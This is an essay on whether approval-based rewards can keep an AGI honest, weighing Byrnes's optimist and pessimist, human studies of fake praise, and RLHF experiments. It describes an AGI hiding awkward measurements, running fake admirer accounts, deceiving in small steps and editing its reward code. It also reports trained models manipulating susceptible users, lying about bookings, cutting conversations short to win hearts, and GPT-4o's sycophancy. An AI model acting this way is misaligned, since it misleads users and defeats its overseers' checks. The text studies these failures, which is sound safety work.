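The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether pride can last without sometimes really winning approval or really getting caught. The pessimist says that people start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so their pride may depend on those real experiences. The optimist hopes that researchers could find the mechanism behind this and adjust it in an AGI. The pessimist doubts it, because the answer depends on whether the AGI's reactions should keep updating at all.

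Byrnes thinks an agent's pride in being honest can survive an extreme imbalance of power only in some set-ups, depending mostly on how the agent came to have that pride.

### Virtues copied from people and virtues grown from a liking

Byrnes describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the *person-first* way, Bob's best friends and favourite celebrities think that wine is wonderful. They are pleased with him when he talks about it, which he finds rewarding. Later, just imagining their pleasure is rewarding, and eventually he thinks of himself as a wine person.

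In the *desire-first* way, Bob starts out loving the taste of wine. Byrnes suggests two routes from there to pride, which can operate together. In the first, Bob gets excited when he meets someone who talks enthusiastically about wine. His excitement turns into admiration for that person, and he becomes proud of being someone a wine lover would admire. The second is some kind of cross-talk in Bob's mind between his own pleasure in wine and his thoughts about how others feel.

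Byrnes used to describe the second route as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. That would be a problem for AGI, because a smart agent would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards thinking it involves no false belief, in which case the effect would be more likely to last in a very intelligent agent. He is still quite unsure, and thinks the question is worth settling.

The difference matters because an AGI with person-first pride learns to value whatever the admired person rewards. Suppose an official approves of 100 of the AGI's reports, of which 90 are honest and 10 only seem honest. The rule "come across as honest" fits all 100 approvals, while "be honest" fits only 90. Byrnes therefore expects the person-first way to produce an AGI with an ordinary drive for status, willing to lie and cheat for approval.

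He considers whether it could still work if the AGI learned honest ways of getting approval before deceptive ones, which would let the designers stop its values from changing in between. But he doubts it would learn the honest ways first, because he expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest.

Byrnes prefers to start with a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. These alone don't make an agent safe, because any agent with goals will want to avoid confusion. But he thinks that in people like him, they grow into pride in being honest and clear with others. An AGI with this pride would report the awkward measurement because it wants everyone, itself included, to understand the dam correctly. He calls such an AGI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", and building one is currently his favourite plan, although he expects it to fail.

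He also has a reason for choosing honesty over helpfulness as the source of pride. Most people don't find it kind or helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement, so an AGI that was proud of being a helpful assistant might mention the measurement once, notice that the official was annoyed, and change the subject.

The evidence for the desire-first way is thin. It rests mainly on Byrnes's account of his own character, and he admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. His pessimist calls it a Rube Goldberg plan that might fail under new technology or a new balance of power. The approach is also in some tension with his view that rewarding curiosity makes an AI harder to align. An AGI that hates confusion could learn a great deal by experimenting on the officials, and only the social half of its pride would discourage that. Still, the approach has one clear advantage over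 copying an official's values. The AGI's interest in the truth would come from something other than her approval, so fooling her wouldn't satisfy it.

### When pride and the wish for future admiration conflict

If Christiano's agent works as intended, it has no desire for future approval that could compete with its respect for Hugh's present judgement. He is unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that way without some goal-directed behaviour emerging, and thinks this is probably the most important question to follow up. An AGI modelled on human Approval Reward would certainly have both motives, because the same drive produces pride in acting well now and a desire to be admired later.

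A crude way to combine them is to score each plan as

S = λF − D,

where *F* is the future approval that the plan would bring, λ is how much the AGI cares about it, and *D* is the disapproval that the AGI imagines while considering the plan, plus any effort involved. Suppose that a better report adds 4 to *F* and takes effort worth 1. The AGI will write it if λ is above 0.25. Hiding the measurement adds 20 to *F* and brings 25 of imagined disapproval, so the AGI will hide it if λ is above 1.25. With λ anywhere between these values, it works hard and stays honest.

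The optimist makes this kind of argument about Sympathy Reward, the drive to see others happy. An extremely strong drive would override everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so the optimist argues that some settings in between should make it useful without letting it take over. The pessimist accepts this but says the argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help much if nobody knows the right setting.

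For approval, the range of λ that makes an AGI both hard-working and honest can disappear as the AGI becomes more capable. It might find a deception that wins 200 units of admiration over several years. If the imagined disapproval is still 25, the AGI will deceive whenever λ is above 0.125, which is lower than the value at which it starts to write better reports. To prevent this, the designers would need to limit how much future approval can count, or make the imagined disapproval grow with the size of the deception.

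The pessimist's main worry, like the earlier one about slowly shifting norms, is that the AGI will find a way around its pride. This resembles what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which an agent that can't take one route to its goal takes the most similar route still open. With λ at 1, the AGI rejects a plan that is worth 20 but brings 25 of disapproval. But suppose it can reach the same result in 40 small steps, such as softening an adjective or shrinking a chart. Each step gains 0.5 and seems only slightly shabby, so it brings just 0.4 of disapproval. Every step is worth taking, and together they add up to the deception that the AGI refused.

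The optimist's reply about foresight applies here too. An AGI that can plan 40 steps ahead can also imagine an official reviewing all 40, and she would be as appalled as before. The pessimist objects that this is inconsistent, because pride was supposed to be safe on the grounds that it isn't about steering the future, yet the optimist now relies on it to keep plans for the future in check.

In response, the optimist compares pride to caring about the story of one's life. A person can want to be decent today and also want the story to turn out well, without seeing the two as rival goals. The pessimist answers that they will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the concern for how the story turns out will be strong enough when they do. The optimist admits this and claims only that the plan might work.

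Most people want others to be happy, but normal people would not force anyone into a machine that simulates a blissful life, which is some evidence for the optimist. The pessimist suspects that humanity may be drifting towards something like that in the long run. The optimist doubts that an AGI with foresight would drift the same way.

Byrnes mostly sides with the optimist. He now thinks the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but he still thinks a real AGI could fail this way if its designers got the balance wrong.

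The balance may also be hard to keep, because the wish for admiration gives the AGI a reason to weaken its own pride. With λ at 1, it will hide the measurement once the imagined disapproval falls below 20. Six of the slightly more lenient replacements described earlier would bring it below 20 if each lowered the disapproval by 1. An imagined official who foresaw the combined result of all six would probably refuse the first.

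## What people do when they know the praise is fake

The case for a belief-based reward depends partly on the claim that people stop enjoying praise once they know nobody means it. Hibbard was sure that a recording of his wife's voice would be no substitute for her. If most people are like that, humans have already evolved to value fake praise less, as designers want an AGI to do. Psychologists have tested the claim with flattering computers, advertising and chatbots, and the results are mixed.

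Let *n* be how good someone feels with no praise, *s* how good they feel after sincere praise, and *f* how good they feel after praise they know is fake. The share of the pleasure that survives the knowledge is

L = (f − n) ÷ (s − n).

*L* is 0 for a person who discounts fake praise completely and 1 for a person who reacts only to the words. In the earlier sock-puppet example, the AGI's machinery counted each account as 1 per cent of an admirer, so its *L* was 0.01.

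### Flattery from computers and shops

The best-known experiment suggests that *L* can be close to 1. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Each player thought of an animal, and the computer asked questions to guess it. When it failed, the player typed in a new question for it to use, and the computer praised some players' questions. Fogg and Nass told one group that this praise reflected the quality of their work and another group that it didn't. Compared with players who got no praise, both groups felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more, and knowing that the praise was empty seemed to make little difference.

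But each group had only about 14 people. If the knowledge had reduced the effect of the praise by 0.4 standard deviations, a comparison that small would have detected the reduction less than one time in five.

In *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, Miura and Nittono ran a version of the game with 60 students and analysed the answers of 50. They told everyone that the computer's comments were random. Students who got mostly praise felt calmer than those who got no comments (8.6 against 7.3 on a scale from 3 to 12), but they didn't like the computer more or rate their own performance significantly higher. Random criticism had a clearer effect on liking. Students who got mostly criticism rated the computer's friendliness 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.6 among those who got no comments.

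The students may not have believed what the researchers told them. Asked afterwards how far the comments had reflected their performance, they gave an average answer of 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the praise group, 10 of the 12 comments were positive, which doesn't look very random. Someone who thinks a compliment has a 50 per cent chance of being sincere should get about half the usual pleasure from it, even if they discount fake praise perfectly. So a high *L* in these experiments could come from doubt about whether the praise was fake. An AGI with a record of the accounts it runs would have much less reason for such doubt.

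Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), tested impersonal flattery by having students read a leaflet in which a new department store complimented them on their sense of style. According to HKUST (2010), people correct for this kind of flattery when they think about it, but some of the good impression survives. Chan and Sengupta therefore measured both the students' considered opinion of the store (the explicit attitude) and their quick reaction to it (the implicit attitude). The flattery improved the quick reaction even in people whose considered opinion allowed for the store's motives.

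Medical Economics reports that the effect was weaker in students who had first affirmed their own worth, which suggests that people discount praise better when they need it less. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reports that the quick reaction also had more influence on what they did later. This fits the earlier account of gut reactions that lag behind belief, although liking a shop isn't the same as enjoying its flattery. The finding also means that designers shouldn't rely on an AGI's claim to ignore fake praise.

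Bystanders are better at spotting flattery than its target is. In experiments that the social psychologist Roos Vonk published in 2002, the targets of flattery judged the flatterer more favourably than bystanders did. A bystander has no reason to hope the compliment is true. An AGI deciding whether its admirers are sincere would be in the target's position.

Shoppers in *Machine talk* (2026), a set of five studies, were more receptive to flattery from robots than from people, but when the praise was sincere, they preferred it from people. They thought human flatterers wanted something for themselves, whereas robots seemed to have no motives.

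### The same words from a person or a machine

Better evidence of a discount comes from experiments in which everyone reads a reply written by an AI, but some think a person wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine such studies, with 6,282 people, for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In one of them, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and read the reply. Those who thought another participant had written it found it more empathic than the others did, with an effect size of 0.34.

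This effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.34 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed in a human author would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and found a somewhat larger effect. Supposedly human replies were rated 9.2 out of 10 on average and replies labelled as AI 8.5, so the AI label lowered the rating by only about 8 per cent. We can't conclude that *L* was 92 per cent, because everyone received a reply and so there is no *n* to subtract. People can also call a reply empathic because of its wording, without feeling much themselves.

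Zhao also asked about different parts of empathy. The label had little effect on whether the writer seemed to understand the situation, but more effect on whether the writer seemed to share the person's feelings and care about them. We would expect this if the discount comes from beliefs about minds, since many people think a machine can work out what is wrong but can't be sorry about it.

Some of the discount may come from general distrust of AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that labelling advice as AI-generated lowered ratings of its reliability about as much as ratings of its empathy. Ratings fell just as much when the advice was labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI.

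People also discount disapproval from an AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 600 people imagine that a supervisor had been rude to them, describe what happened, and listen to the same supportive message. Those who thought the message came from an AI were less anxious and worried less about what the support-giver thought of them than those who thought it came from a coworker. A second study with 1,099 people found the same difference when the supposed human was a stranger on a helpline.

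| Study | People compared | What they rated | Effect of a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy of the reply | 0.34 higher |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy of the reply | 0.47 higher |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | 700 | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 higher |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, first study | 600 | Fear of being judged | 0.44 higher |
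| Raveendhran and Foulk, first study | 600 | Anxiety | 0.57 higher |

A person who has just had a row with their boss may be glad that a machine won't judge them. Feeling unjudged by machines is less welcome in an AGI. If the designers used simple automated monitors to save the officials' time, a belief-based AGI would know that the monitors had no opinion of it and might feel no shame in front of them. People do sometimes mind how machines treat them, though. Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson reported in 2004 that people felt about as bad when a computer left them out of an online ball-tossing game as when other people did.

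People usually know when they are talking to a machine, and the machine may write better than a person. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), separately varied whether a reply was written by an AI or a human and which of the two it was labelled as. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard, but an AI label made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate.

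In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In three of the four studies, they imagined an event, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep, and then took a reply from a deck truthfully labelled "human" or "AI". In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Participants chose the human source between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 when trained crisis responders and other writers selected for their empathy wrote them.

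The participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, even though they knew it was an AI. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may not naturally consider that empathy takes an AI no effort. If so, the wording of the replies changed what people believed about the writer. A reward computed from an AGI's beliefs could have the same weakness if convincing signs of admiration can make those beliefs false.

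These people's choices conflicted with what they rated highly. That conflict might not last in an AGI, because its preferences would drift towards whatever brought more reward, as the robot's do once it tries the wire.

Most of these experiments measure a reaction to a single reply, but PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week trial. Students who texted another student every day became less lonely, while those who texted an empathetic chatbot did not. Perhaps comfort from a machine feels good at the time without meeting the need behind it. But a fellow student might also become a friend, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the chatbot has no feelings.

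### Hired applause and invented readers

Experiments rarely give people the chance to fake their own approval, so the best evidence comes from performers and writers who have done it. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the emperor Nero recruited more than 5,000 young men to applaud his singing. They learned several styles of clapping from Alexandria, including "the bees" and "the roof tiles".

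Nero knew that these men were clapping on his orders, and he seems to have enjoyed it anyway. But Suetonius also says that he was very nervous in competitions and treated the judges with great deference, although none of them would have dared to vote against him. Perhaps he wanted a verdict he hadn't arranged and had made that impossible. Suetonius wrote decades later and disliked Nero, so the details are not very reliable.

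The hired clappers of nineteenth-century Paris, known as the claque, were there to get the rest of the audience to applaud. Auguste Levasseur led the claque at the Paris Opéra in the 1830s. He went to rehearsals, discussed with the director where the applause should come, and placed his men around the hall so that others would join in. Some of them specialised in laughing or crying. Singers also paid him, sometimes because they feared the claque would ruin their performance if they didn't.

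A singer who pays 40 people to clap and hears 400 clapping can reasonably think that the remaining 360 joined in for some other reason. Some of the 360 clapped only because the first 40 did, but their enthusiasm may still be real. This resembles the third row of the earlier sock-puppet table, in which a fake crowd won over three officials. Singers could enjoy winning over the rest of the audience without taking any pleasure in the applause they paid for.

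Walt Whitman wrote anonymous reviews of the first edition of *Leaves of Grass* in 1855, one of which began by saying that America had a bard at last. When Ralph Waldo Emerson sent him a letter of real praise, Whitman had a line from the letter stamped on the spine of the next edition. He evidently didn't think his own reviews were an adequate substitute, though Emerson's famous name would also sell more books.

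The internet made it easier for authors to praise their own books under other names. In 2004, a fault on Amazon's Canadian site briefly showed the names of people who had posted anonymous reviews, revealing that the novelist John Rechy had given his own book five stars. He said that authors needed some way to answer anonymous attacks. In 2012, the thriller writer Stephen Leather told an audience at a crime-writing festival that he used various names to talk about his books online, and sometimes had conversations with himself. He described this as a way to create interest in the books.

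R. J. Ellory, another crime novelist, admitted the same year that he had praised his own work under false names and criticised his rivals' books. The historian Orlando Figes had admitted similar conduct in 2010, after first denying it. An author who only wants to read praise of himself gains nothing by attacking a rival, so the attacks make more sense as attempts to influence customers and colleagues, or as expressions of envy.

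These cases suggest that the authors mainly wanted to influence real readers. Someone who enjoyed fake praise for its own sake could write it in a private notebook. But nobody would catch them, so most known cases would be public even if private fake praise were common. People also explain themselves after they are caught, when it is probably less embarrassing to say they wanted sales than to admit they enjoyed their own compliments. The record can therefore show that people fake approval to get more real approval, but not how much they enjoy the fake praise itself.

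### Philosophers on praise that isn't worth having

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith says that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, meaning that they want to be the sort of person who deserves praise even if nobody gives it. His example is a woman who wears make-up and receives compliments on her complexion. Smith thinks she should get little pleasure from them, because they ought to remind her of what people would say about her real face.

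The people who compliment her are real and sincere. She resembles an AGI whose officials admire a report because they don't know about the measurement it hides. To apply Smith's discount, the designers would have to reward the AGI for what the officials *would* feel if they knew everything. Suppose an official feels 1 about the report as it stands but would feel −1 if she knew about the measurement. A belief-based reward gives the AGI 1, while one based on Smith's idea gives it −1.

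Smith accepts that some people enjoy praise they haven't earned. He describes a liar who invents adventures to impress his companions, then looks at himself through their eyes and admires what he sees. Smith thinks this is ridiculous. An AGI with a belief-based reward and no pride in honesty would be very like this man. *Flattery* (2008), a more recent philosophical analysis, similarly connects flattery to self-deception.

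According to Smith, people are most tempted to manage their reputations when they can't be sure how good their work is. He says poets form factions and campaign for praise, whereas mathematicians can be certain of their results and don't much mind what the public thinks. He gives Isaac Newton as an example of a calm mathematician, but during his quarrel with Leibniz over who had invented the calculus, Newton secretly drafted the Royal Society's report in his own favour and then reviewed it anonymously. Newton knew his mathematics was right, but he still wanted other people to say he had got there first.

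Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) gives a reason why forced admiration might lose its value. Two people fight because each wants the other's recognition. One gives in to save his life and becomes the other's slave. Alexandre Kojève, whose lectures in Paris in the 1930s made this passage famous, argued that the slave's recognition can't satisfy the master, because the master wanted recognition from an equal and doesn't regard the slave as one.

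Kojève's argument is about the weight *w* in the formula for the AGI's reward. If 20 independent officials admire the AGI and each has a weight of 1, the reward is 20. If the AGI dominates them and their weights fall to 0.1, the reward is only 2, even if they admire it just as much. Kojève's master discovers this too late, but an AGI that plans well might foresee it and so have a reason to leave the officials free.

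Still, powerful people often seem happy enough with their flunkies. The argument also creates a problem for designers, because if approval counts only when it comes from an equal, a very capable AGI might lose interest in human approval without dominating anybody. At a weight of 0.1, the officials' honest admiration is worth no more than their forced admiration. The AGI might then turn to other AGIs for approval, the possibility behind the earlier comparison with birds.

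In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank and believe it is all really happening. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to use it, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine offers only the experience. In the terms used earlier for self-deception, they judge the machine by their present estimate of what would be true, not by what they would later believe.

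Surveys partly support him. In a survey Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 per cent of students declined to enter the machine. But people might refuse because they dislike change or distrust the equipment. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along because of a mistake, and could now leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay. When the story didn't describe their real life, 46 per cent preferred to stay. When their real life was as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did.

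The survey questions are hypothetical and concern a whole life, of which fake admiration is only one part. Still, the difference between the surveys suggests an AGI that would refuse fake admirers might be reluctant to give them up if it already had them. It would be safer to test an AGI both ways, by offering it fake approval and by offering to take some away.

### Human limits that an AGI might not share

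People who fake approval usually make mistakes. The profile behind Figes's anonymous reviews had the nickname "orlando-birkbeck", which combined his first name with the college where he taught. An AGI is unlikely to be so careless, and it could study every published account of how earlier fakers got caught.

An AGI would still find it harder to keep many fake accounts secret than a few. In the earlier example, a campaign with 1,000 accounts was worthwhile only if the risk of exposure was below about 9 per cent. If discovering any one account could expose the rest, and the risks are independent, each account must have less than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of discovery. That is far harder than keeping a few pseudonyms secret, as a novelist might. But if 10 accounts were enough to sway the three officials, each could have a risk of about 1 in 110. A capable AGI might therefore use fewer fake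 accounts than it could run.

People also learn from getting caught. Most children tell many lies that their parents see through, and by adulthood they have some idea of how it feels to be found out. An AGI might have much less of this experience, because in training it would get caught only when its designers noticed. This matters if the pessimist in Byrnes's debate is right to suspect that pride depends on that experience.

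The writers also had rivals who could expose them. The novelist Jeremy Duns publicly identified Ellory's false names. Figes had criticised the work of other historians of Russia, who had a motive to find out who was responsible and the standing to make people listen. They didn't need to be cleverer than he was. The officials who read the AGI's reports may not have that advantage. Another AGI could be a suitable rival, provided it gained from exposing the first one rather than from joining in.

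None of the people in these experiments or scandals could change how much pleasure they got from fake praise, whatever they told themselves about it. An AGI with access to its own reward code might be able to set *L* to 0 or 1. We can infer very little from the human evidence about which it would choose, since the closest we have is surveys about an imaginary machine. But people often enjoy praise even when they know it's fake, which is one reason for designers not to give an AGI that access.

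## What present AI systems do when trained on approval

Companies train language models to give answers that people like, though nobody has built an approval-driven AGI. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is trained to score well on the predictions. This reward is cue-based and, in Byrnes's sense, behaviorist. Experiments on such models can therefore show what a cue-based reward teaches, but none tests a belief-based reward in an agent that models other minds.

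### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked it when the chatbot encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when told. They couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot could lie about the booking without immediate risk.

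The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

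A little arithmetic shows why so small a minority can be enough. Suppose that manipulating a susceptible user gains 1 unit of approval and trying it on anyone else loses 1. A model that treats everybody alike gains from manipulation only if more than half of its users are susceptible. But suppose that it can sort users, and that it puts a fraction *e* of each group in the wrong one. If a fraction *f* of users is susceptible, manipulating everyone who seems susceptible gains, per user,

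f(1 − e) − (1 − f)e = f − e.

With *f* at 2 per cent, manipulation increases expected reward if the model sorts more than 98 per cent of users correctly. The simulated users' descriptions made sorting easy, although the result also held when no user was described as gullible. The report-writing AGI would know each of its 20 officials individually, so one credulous official could be enough to make manipulation worthwhile, even under a belief-based reward.

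Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were susceptible. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a designer who read that reasoning might conclude that the model was well-meaning but misguided.

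The researchers decided what the simulated users would like, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users are susceptible. It was also done in 2024 on small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Later work has used real users and larger models.

### Hearts from real users

Meta tried an approval reward on the public, training a model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart, known as a Love Reaction (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users gave one to about 0.1 per cent of messages. Hearts seemed to be a good sign of satisfaction, since people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's scores closely matched the real changes in hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

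Meta then trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using the predictor as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with a version trained without the predictor. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
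| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of specification gaming. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

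The hearts came from real people who presumably meant them. The 28 per cent increase amounted to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and the chatbot became noticeably less helpful. The predictor had been accurate for models that were not trained to score well on it, but this did not guarantee that it would stay accurate for a model that was. Designers who test an approval reward on an AGI's past reports would face the same problem.

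### Competing for an audience of 20

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience of 20 simulated people, each with their own personality, which happens to be the size of the AGI's audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The audience compared two versions of each message, and the model trained on whichever version the majority preferred. Audience members saw the messages but not the product descriptions or news articles behind them, so they had no direct way to tell whether a model had made something up.

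In a second training method, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. This is a small step towards an agent that models minds, although the reward still came from the audience's choices. The table shows the percentage of messages in which another AI found a problem, before and after this kind of training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
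|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Across the two training methods, problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and the last row has an exception to the overall trend. Llama's posts became more popular and also more accurate, so winning over an audience that can't check doesn't always require deceiving it. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won hardly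 any more customers, so some of the dishonesty may have been a side effect with no benefit.

Simulated customers might be easier to please than real ones. To check this, El and Zou asked people to choose between pairs of sales pitches by Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

### Wrong answers that look right

The best-known evidence that approval training leads models to mislead real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), though problems with this evidence have since emerged. In the study, models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged whether the answers were right, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who could program judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more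 money for correct judgements.

RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent under one reward and from 47 to 70 per cent under another. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained models were better at inventing evidence that sounded relevant. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests the students tried.

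This is a problem for weighting each official by her discernment, or how much more often she approves of good reports than of bad ones. If the readers accepted right answers as often as before, their discernment fell by about 0.24, even though only the answers they judged had changed. Designers therefore couldn't measure an official's discernment once and keep using the figure while the AGI's writing became more persuasive.

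Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect came from mistakes in the set-up. The three accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had also worked on the experiment with susceptible users. But they say the code cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of questions became unanswerable, so the language model couldn't learn to answer them correctly. They add that the reward model never received the passages at all, so it couldn't be used to check whether answers were correct.

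Chandna and colleagues reran one of the question-answering experiments with full passages, a newer model and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So passage length can't explain the whole difference. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, or rerun the other question-answering experiment or the programming one. They found that about 30 per cent of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

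The criticism makes the 2024 result a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the officials who read about the dam are much like a reward model that has never seen the passage. The two studies suggest that approval can teach accuracy when the judge has the evidence and the writer has enough information to be right, but is more likely to teach persuasion when those conditions aren't met.

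### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

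The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. The company called this an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison that removed only the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we don't know how much of the change that reward caused.

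The problem got through several checks before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company gave that result more weight.

Such trials measure thumbs ratings, among other things. OpenAI had therefore trained the update on one of the signals it used to check the update, which made a good trial result less informative. If the report-writing AGI trains on the officials' opinion of it, asking them whether the new version is better is a weak test for the same reason.

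The release finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a small change in a reward can affect a very large number of conversations before anyone is sure something is wrong.

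### How sycophantic models are now

Users are often right, so how often a model agrees with them is a poor measure of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite such agreement and sent them to 14 models. An AI grader decided which replies were inappropriate, and its decisions matched the human judges' majority verdict on about 92 per cent of a test sample.

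Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even if the conversation was somebody else's. A long stretch of neutral text slightly lowered it. Personal context therefore seems to encourage agreement even when it gives no information about what the user thinks. An AGI that keeps notes on 20 officials would always have such context.

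Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether raters prefer flattery. They compared preferred with rejected answers in three collections of human ratings, and in all three the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right.

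The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The designers of an approval reward can choose whose approval counts and what question those people answer, and these figures suggest that the choice makes a large difference.

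A weak preference for agreement can still have a strong effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of this amplification, and the standard textbook model of RLHF is enough to show the idea. Let δ be how much more reward a flattering answer gets than a plain one, and let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to how it was before training. Full training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

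e^(δ/β).

If raters choose the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time, δ is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that flattered in 10 per cent of its answers would end up flattering in about 45 per cent, even though the raters' preference stays at 55 to 45. These figures are only illustrative, because real training usually stops earlier and the raters' other preferences pull in other directions.

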